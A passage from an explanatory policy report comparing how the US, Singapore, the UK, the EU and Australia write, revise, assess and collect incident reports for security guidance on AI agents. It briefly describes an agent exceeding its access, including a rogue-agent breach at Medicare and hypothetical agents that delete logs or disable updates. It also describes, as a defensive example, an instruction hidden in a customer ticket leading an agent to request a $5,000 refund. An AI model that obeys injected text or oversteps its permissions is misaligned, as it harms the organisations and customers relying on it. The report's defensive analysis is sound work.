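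A year later, the agency opened a consultation on an addendum about securing agentic AI. The addendum supplements the guidelines, so an organisation applies the general advice first and then the additions for agents. NIST's planned overlay has a similar structure but builds on a catalogue of controls instead of voluntary guidelines. The addendum keeps all the agency's extra advice on agents in one document, which the agency can revise without reopening the guidelines. But neither document comes with a rating or an assessment, so an organisation that skips the addendum may never hear about the omission.

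Another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, went further in January 2026 with a model governance framework specifically for agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, keep humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Of these governments, Singapore has come closest to the top of the scale, a separate framework for agents. But the framework covers security as one concern among several, and it too is voluntary.

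Singapore's example weakens the claim that a separate document on agents is impractical. It is less useful for deciding whether agents need a separate security domain, because the agency that writes Singapore's cyber security guidance chose to write an addendum. A different body wrote a full framework, but it addressed broader questions, such as who answers for an agent's decisions, for which there is less existing structure.

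### The United Kingdom's code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. The code has 13 principles on matters such as designing for security, protecting the supply chain, testing and monitoring. It is separate from the general rules for software, but none of its principles is specific to agents.

Several of the code's provisions suit agents anyway. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, the code calls for limiting its permissions to those it needs to function and assessing their risk. The phone company would have to justify its agent's access to the payment system under that provision, just as it would under a rule that mentioned agents. The code is less useful for delegation between agents, or for an agent that decides for itself how to reach a goal.

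ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles, none of which is specifically for agents. It adds wording that a customer can put into a contract and a supplier can claim to meet. A British company buying a finished agent could therefore require its vendor to comply with the standard, but would still need to write its own clauses on tools and human approval.

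Britain's general AI code has no section on agents. Its specific advice on them comes mainly from the separate joint guidance of May 2026, which the country's National Cyber Security Centre signed.

### The European Union's AI Act

Of the four, only the European Union has a binding law on the security of AI as such. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several kinds of attack that measures should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention prompt injection or agents, but the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents because it covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

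The Act classifies systems by their use. AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity is high-risk. The phone company's refund agent probably isn't, in which case Article 15 wouldn't apply to it. The water utility's maintenance agent is a borderline case. It only proposes settings, but if the utility relied on those proposals to keep the network safe, a regulator might well treat the agent as a safety component. That decision wouldn't depend on whether the system was an agent or a simple predictive model.

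Unlike a separate chapter on agents, this approach does not require a definition of what counts as an agent. It also puts the strictest duties on the uses that could do most harm. But it overlooks systems that are dangerous mainly because of their access. An office agent that can read 40,000 files and send email would be classed as low-risk because of its purpose, yet it is among the agents security teams have most reason to worry about.

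In 2023 the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, issued a framework of good practice for AI with three layers, covering general cyber security, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular sectors. It has no layer for agents, which is unsurprising for 2023. The layers are still a reasonable way to think about the utility's agent, which needs ordinary account security, protection against prompt injection, and sector-specific rules written by people who understand pumps.

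### The documents compared

In the table, "voluntary" refers to the document itself, but a regulator or a contract can still make its measures compulsory. The table also includes Australia for comparison.

| Document | Date | Status | Form of treatment | Binding or voluntary | On agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NIST Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft, with no later draft by mid-November 2026 | Profile for AI in general | Voluntary | Notes in some outcomes; NIST prefers adding more to a separate section |
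| US: NIST SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Outline, January 2026 | In development | Overlays by type of AI | Voluntary | One planned volume for single-agent and multi-agent systems |
| US: AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Launched | Standards and research programme | Voluntary | Entirely about agents, but has no measures to apply |
| Singapore: guidelines on securing AI systems | October 2024 | Published | Guidance on AI in general | Voluntary | No separate part |
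| Singapore: addendum on agentic AI | October 2025 | Issued for consultation | Supplement to the guidelines | Voluntary | Entirely about agents |
| Singapore: model governance framework for agentic AI | January 2026 | Published | Governance framework of its own | Voluntary | Entirely about agents, with security as one part |
| UK: code of practice for the cyber security of AI | January 2025 | Published | Code for AI in general | Voluntary | No principle specific to agents |
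| ETSI EN 304 223 | Follows a 2025 specification | Published | Technical standard for AI in general | Voluntary | No principle specific to agents |
| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | 2024 | In force, with duties phased in | Law that sorts AI by use | Binding for high-risk systems | Covers agents without naming them |
| EU: ENISA framework for AI | 2023 | Published | Layered guidance | Voluntary | No layer for agents |
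| Australia: Information Security Manual and ASD Essentials | September and October 2026 | Published | Controls in the common catalogue, and no chapter | Voluntary until a department or regulator requires it | Seven controls name agents or agentic applications |

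## How the guidance is written and revised

Most government guidance on AI agents is voluntary, unfinished or both, partly because it is so new. After an incident prompts a security measure, it can take years for that measure to become a rule that auditors check. ASD published the Essential Eight in 2017, but the Department of Home Affairs has required Maturity Level Two across all eight measures only since July 2022. Where a government puts its advice on agents also determines how quickly it can change that advice and how soon anyone will have to follow it.

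### From an incident to a published document

Agencies start from the attacks they have seen. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) last made major changes to the Essential Eight in November 2023. According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), the agency drew on threat intelligence, incidents it had responded to, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and its experience of helping organisations apply the measures. ASD has plenty of evidence about attackers, and The Straits Times reports that it issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80 per cent. It probably has much less evidence about AI agents that cause harm without an attacker, because the companies running them often don't have to report it.

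The way the guidance is drafted can reinforce this imbalance. Information Age (2026) reports that ASD matched many of the Actions in the Essentials to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This matching gives drafters a ready justification for a measure against stolen passwords, but not for one against an agent that disables updates.

ASD's consultation on the enterprise IT chapter ran for four weeks, from 15 June to 12 July 2026. In its notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said it was consulting government, industry, regulators and organisations that already used the Essential Eight. They had to log in to its partnership programme's portal to comment. About 150,000 businesses belong to the programme, so many could comment, but an academic or a member of the public without an account had no obvious way to take part.

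NIST works more openly than ASD, but more slowly. Its online working sessions on the Cyber AI Profile included live polls, and NIST circulated its options for agents beforehand. Someone who wanted a separate section on agents could therefore read why NIST was against it and reply before the next draft. That draft hadn't appeared by mid-November 2026, whereas ASD launched three chapters four months after opening its consultation.

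Some documents also need the signatures of allied agencies. Five countries signed the May 2026 guidance on agents, and Cyber Daily describes further joint advice on AI-driven threats, including faster patching and tighter access control. A joint document gives a multinational company the same advice in each country. But every signatory has to accept the wording, which probably favours general advice, and none can easily revise the text alone. Singapore's cyber security agency had already drafted an addendum on agents but didn't sign the May guidance.

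### From publication to obligation

Even a compulsory measure may not cover the whole government. Home Affairs' rule on the Essential Eight binds only non-corporate entities such as departments, which made up 102 of the 194 government entities in June 2025. The other 92, corporate bodies and government companies, didn't have to comply.

Home Affairs can act faster by issuing a Direction. It issued five in 2024–25, including a ban on products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and every entity reported full compliance, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. But removing one product is much easier than limiting the permissions of every agent in a department, so a Direction on agents might not achieve the same compliance.

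Private operators usually get longer. New risk management rules for some critical infrastructure, including water and electricity, began on 10 June 2026. Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure* explains that operators have 12 or 24 months to comply, depending on the requirement, and that the government extended some of these periods after consultation. A water utility could therefore have until June 2028 to meet some of the rules.

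Contracts can make guidance compulsory too. *Replacing the ASD Essential Eight*, a page on an IT supplier's website, points out that contracts, tenders and cyber insurance policies still refer to the Essential Eight. A supplier might have to keep reporting a maturity level to its customers after ASD retires the scheme.

The last step is assessment, much of which relies on self-reporting. ASD's figures come mainly from a survey of government entities. The Australian National Audit Office examines a few of these entities more closely. In one audit, it made ten recommendations to Services Australia and nine to AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency. Both agencies agreed to all the recommendations they received.

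The results also depend on what an assessment covers. IDM reports that 92 per cent of entities achieved "Effective compliance" with the Protective Security Policy Framework in 2024–25, but only 22 per cent reached Maturity Level Two of the Essential Eight. The first figure covers all kinds of protective security in 100 non-corporate entities, while the second covers eight technical measures across every type of entity.

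### How often each document changes

| Document | How it changes | Advantage for advice on agents | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Security Manual | A new edition about every three months | ASD can add or withdraw a control quickly | Organisations have to keep up |
| Essential Eight | Occasional revisions, most recently in November 2023 | A stable target | No revision has covered agents |
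| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Successive drafts, with public comment | Critics can influence the result | No final version to cite |
| One-off joint guidance | Whenever the agencies decide | Quick to issue on a new subject | May stay in use after it is out of date |

The manual has been the quickest way to turn advice on agents into controls. ASD added its main controls on agents in September 2026, four months after the joint guidance. But frequent changes can waste work. The control on OWASP's top ten risks lasted only 18 months, so a company that took a year to comply would have met it for about six months.

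The Essential Eight, by contrast, is updated too rarely. Epic IT's *Essential Eight replacement tracker* (2026) confirms that the November 2023 version was still current in mid-September 2026. Most of the products now sold as agents didn't exist when ASD wrote that version.

Agencies can also revise one-off guidance. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, is already in its second version. Without a regular schedule, though, someone who finds a two-year-old document on agents can't tell whether the agency still endorses it. Printing a review date on the cover would take almost no effort.

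### Why agencies seemed to go backwards

The share of government entities at Maturity Level Two rose from 19 per cent in 2022 to 25 per cent in 2023 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023), then fell to 15 per cent. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024) reported to Parliament that the proportion "has declined", which sounds as if agencies had become lax about security. The share recovered to 22 per cent in 2025.

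ASD attributes the fall mainly to the November 2023 revision, which made Level Two harder to reach. The biggest change was to multi-factor authentication. Earlier versions hadn't specified what counted as a factor, so some agencies relied on weak ones such as security questions. The new version required something the user has as well as something the user knows, and a method that resists phishing. The share of entities at Level Two for this measure fell from 54 per cent to 23, then rose to 34 in 2025.

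Attackers were increasingly misusing legitimate programs already on victims' computers, so ASD also moved the requirement to apply Microsoft's blocklist for such programs from Level Three to Level Two. Agencies that hadn't applied the list lost their Level Two rating for controlling which programs can run.

An entity's overall level is the level of its weakest measure. Suppose a department was at Level Two on every measure in October 2023, and its staff logged in with a password and a security question. Under the new rules, it would have dropped below Level Two overall even if its settings had not changed. Horlyck told iTnews that this effect was real and arose because ASD kept adding responses to new attack techniques to the existing levels.

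The figures are consistent with his account. Over the same year, for example, the share of entities at Level Two for patching operating systems rose from 46 to 51 per cent. Still, a department becomes easier to break into if attackers improve and its defences don't, so the lower rating partly reflected a real weakness. ASD could have shown how much of the fall came from the new rules by scoring agencies under both the old and new rules for a year.

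The Essentials are meant to avoid this problem by separating measures against new threats from a fixed series of levels. Organisations report on each area separately, so a weak login method no longer lowers the result for backups. Gliddon reports that ASD's Jayden Cooke said the agency would be able to add guidance without redesigning the model or "creating regulatory impacts".

This should help, but a rating of effectiveness can also fall. If ASD decided in 2028 that every agent needed fresh authorisation for each task, an identity system rated good in 2027 might get a lower rating without having changed. The promise about regulation also depends on how regulators refer to the framework. If a rule requires organisations to follow the current Essentials, every revision changes their obligations. If it specifies the October 2026 edition, later advice on agents won't bind anyone until the regulator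 updates the rule.

### Two frameworks at once

In June 2026, Horlyck expected ASD to keep both frameworks active for a while, start phasing out the Essential Eight in about 12 months and retire it in 24. The Essential Eight would then retire in mid-2028, or in October 2028 if ASD counts from the launch of the Essentials. According to iTnews, government agencies face assessment against both frameworks in 2027, and it is not settled when the Essentials will become mandatory.

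Two assessments mean more work, but they should also show how the results compare. If a department reaches Level Two on the old list and gets a poor rating under the Essentials in the same year, it can't attribute the difference to a change in its security.

The transition is slow compared with the technology. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would double six times in the 24-month transition, growing 64-fold. If AI could complete a one-hour task at the start, it could complete a 64-hour task by the end, more than a week and a half of full-time work. In the three months between editions of the manual, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.7.

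Task length doesn't measure security risk, and the trend may not hold. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete a database in seconds, while a far more capable one without access can't delete it. Much of the advice in the Essentials will be as useful in 2028 as it is now. The calculation is mainly a reason why any document that takes two years to replace should leave out details that depend on how agents currently work.

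### Outcomes and specific controls

The wording of a measure affects how often it needs revision. An outcome such as "only authorised people and programs can approve a payment" could apply to a clerk, a payroll script or the phone company's refund agent, and would probably still apply after several generations of AI. A specific control might require the harness to reject any refund above $100 that an employee hasn't approved. An assessor can check that in a minute by requesting a $101 refund, but the rule may need rewriting if the company gives the agent a new way to pay.

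Loose wording caused the trouble with multi-factor authentication, and it could cause similar trouble in an outcome written for agents. If a framework asked only for "human oversight" of important actions, one company might have an employee check each payment, while another might send an employee a weekly summary.

Specific controls can also make a system seem safer than it is. An assessor can verify the manual's perplexity check just by seeing that it is running, but a company could pass that assessment and still be open to any attack written in fluent English.

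A framework can use both kinds of wording if it puts them in separate documents. The Essentials could state that text from outsiders must never expand what an agent is allowed to do, and the manual could describe current ways to enforce and test this. ASD could then replace the tests every few months without changing the outcome that regulators cite. Gliddon reports that ASD wants the two documents to stay closely linked, so this division would fit its plans.

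### Who will judge the results

Outcomes leave more to the assessor's judgement. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), warned in Information Age that boards could receive "'fully effective' ratings that nobody can stand behind". He wants assessors to have recognised skills and certifications. ACS certifies technology professionals, so it would benefit from this, but his concern is reasonable because two competent people can disagree much more easily about whether a control is effective than about whether it exists.

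Australia's roughly 400 registered assessors will probably face more pressure in 2027, when agencies have to deal with two frameworks. Agents also make assessment harder, because testing a harness requires knowing which forbidden requests to try. Even assessors with years of experience checking patch records may never have done this. ASD could reduce the need for specialists by publishing a standard set of tests, such as requesting an oversized refund, hiding an instruction in a ticket and attempting to delete logs.

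### Incident reports as a source for revisions

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can improve its advice on agents only if it learns what goes wrong with them, and even government reporting is patchy. In 2025, only 35 per cent of government entities said they had reported at least half of the cyber security incidents on their networks to ASD. Entities have to report only significant incidents and those that other rules make reportable, and ASD suggests that many of the unreported incidents were minor. It also warns that poorer reporting reduces its ability to help.

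The definition of an incident could exclude much of the most useful evidence about agents. The Information Security Manual requires an incident to compromise business operations or have a significant probability of doing so. Suppose an instruction in a customer's ticket causes the phone company's agent to request a $5,000 refund, and the harness blocks it. Business continues, so the company might reasonably decide there was no incident. ASD would then never learn which wording led to the request or which control stopped the payment.

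Existing law covers only a small part of this. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* reports that 2024 legislation requires businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million to disclose ransomware and extortion payments within 72 hours. An agent that enters a server without demanding money doesn't trigger that duty. The legislation also created "limited use" protections, which restrict what the government can do with information companies provide about incidents, to reassure them that regulators won't use it against them.

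After the Medicare incident, the government proposed a reporting duty for AI companies. According to a digest published at the start of October by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, companies would report rogue-agent incidents to both the affected organisation and ASD, and the government hoped to introduce a bill before the end of the year (ASPI, 2026). Reporting directly to ASD would avoid a delay like the one Information Age found after OpenAI emailed Services Australia, when the National Cyber Security Coordinator and other senior officials heard nothing for nine days.

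On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted them all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation's more cautious wording, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, so AI companies still had no new duty to report in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Parliament that they would welcome such a duty.

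The review also recommended looking at protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the limited use rules. This could produce much better evidence, because near misses show which controls worked. But the government is considering a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The law firm Ashurst warned in 2024 that limited use protections don't necessarily prevent a criminal investigation. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to disclose as little as the law allows, unless Parliament makes clear how the protections and the offence would interact.

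The government hasn't published the review's findings, so people who write frameworks elsewhere can learn only a limited amount from it. Services Australia also helped to run the review, although its own handling of OpenAI's email was part of what happened. Another Australian body, the Cyber Incident Review Board, could examine a future case. The Cyber Security Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) establishes the board and has a section on its independence.

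ASD might learn little about ordinary agents even from a strong reporting law. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the proposed obligations would apply to frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. The phone company and the water utility, the kind of organisation the Essentials is for, would have no duty to report under them. ASD could ask its partners to report agent failures and near misses voluntarily, on a short form recording what the agent could access, what it tried to do and what stopped it.
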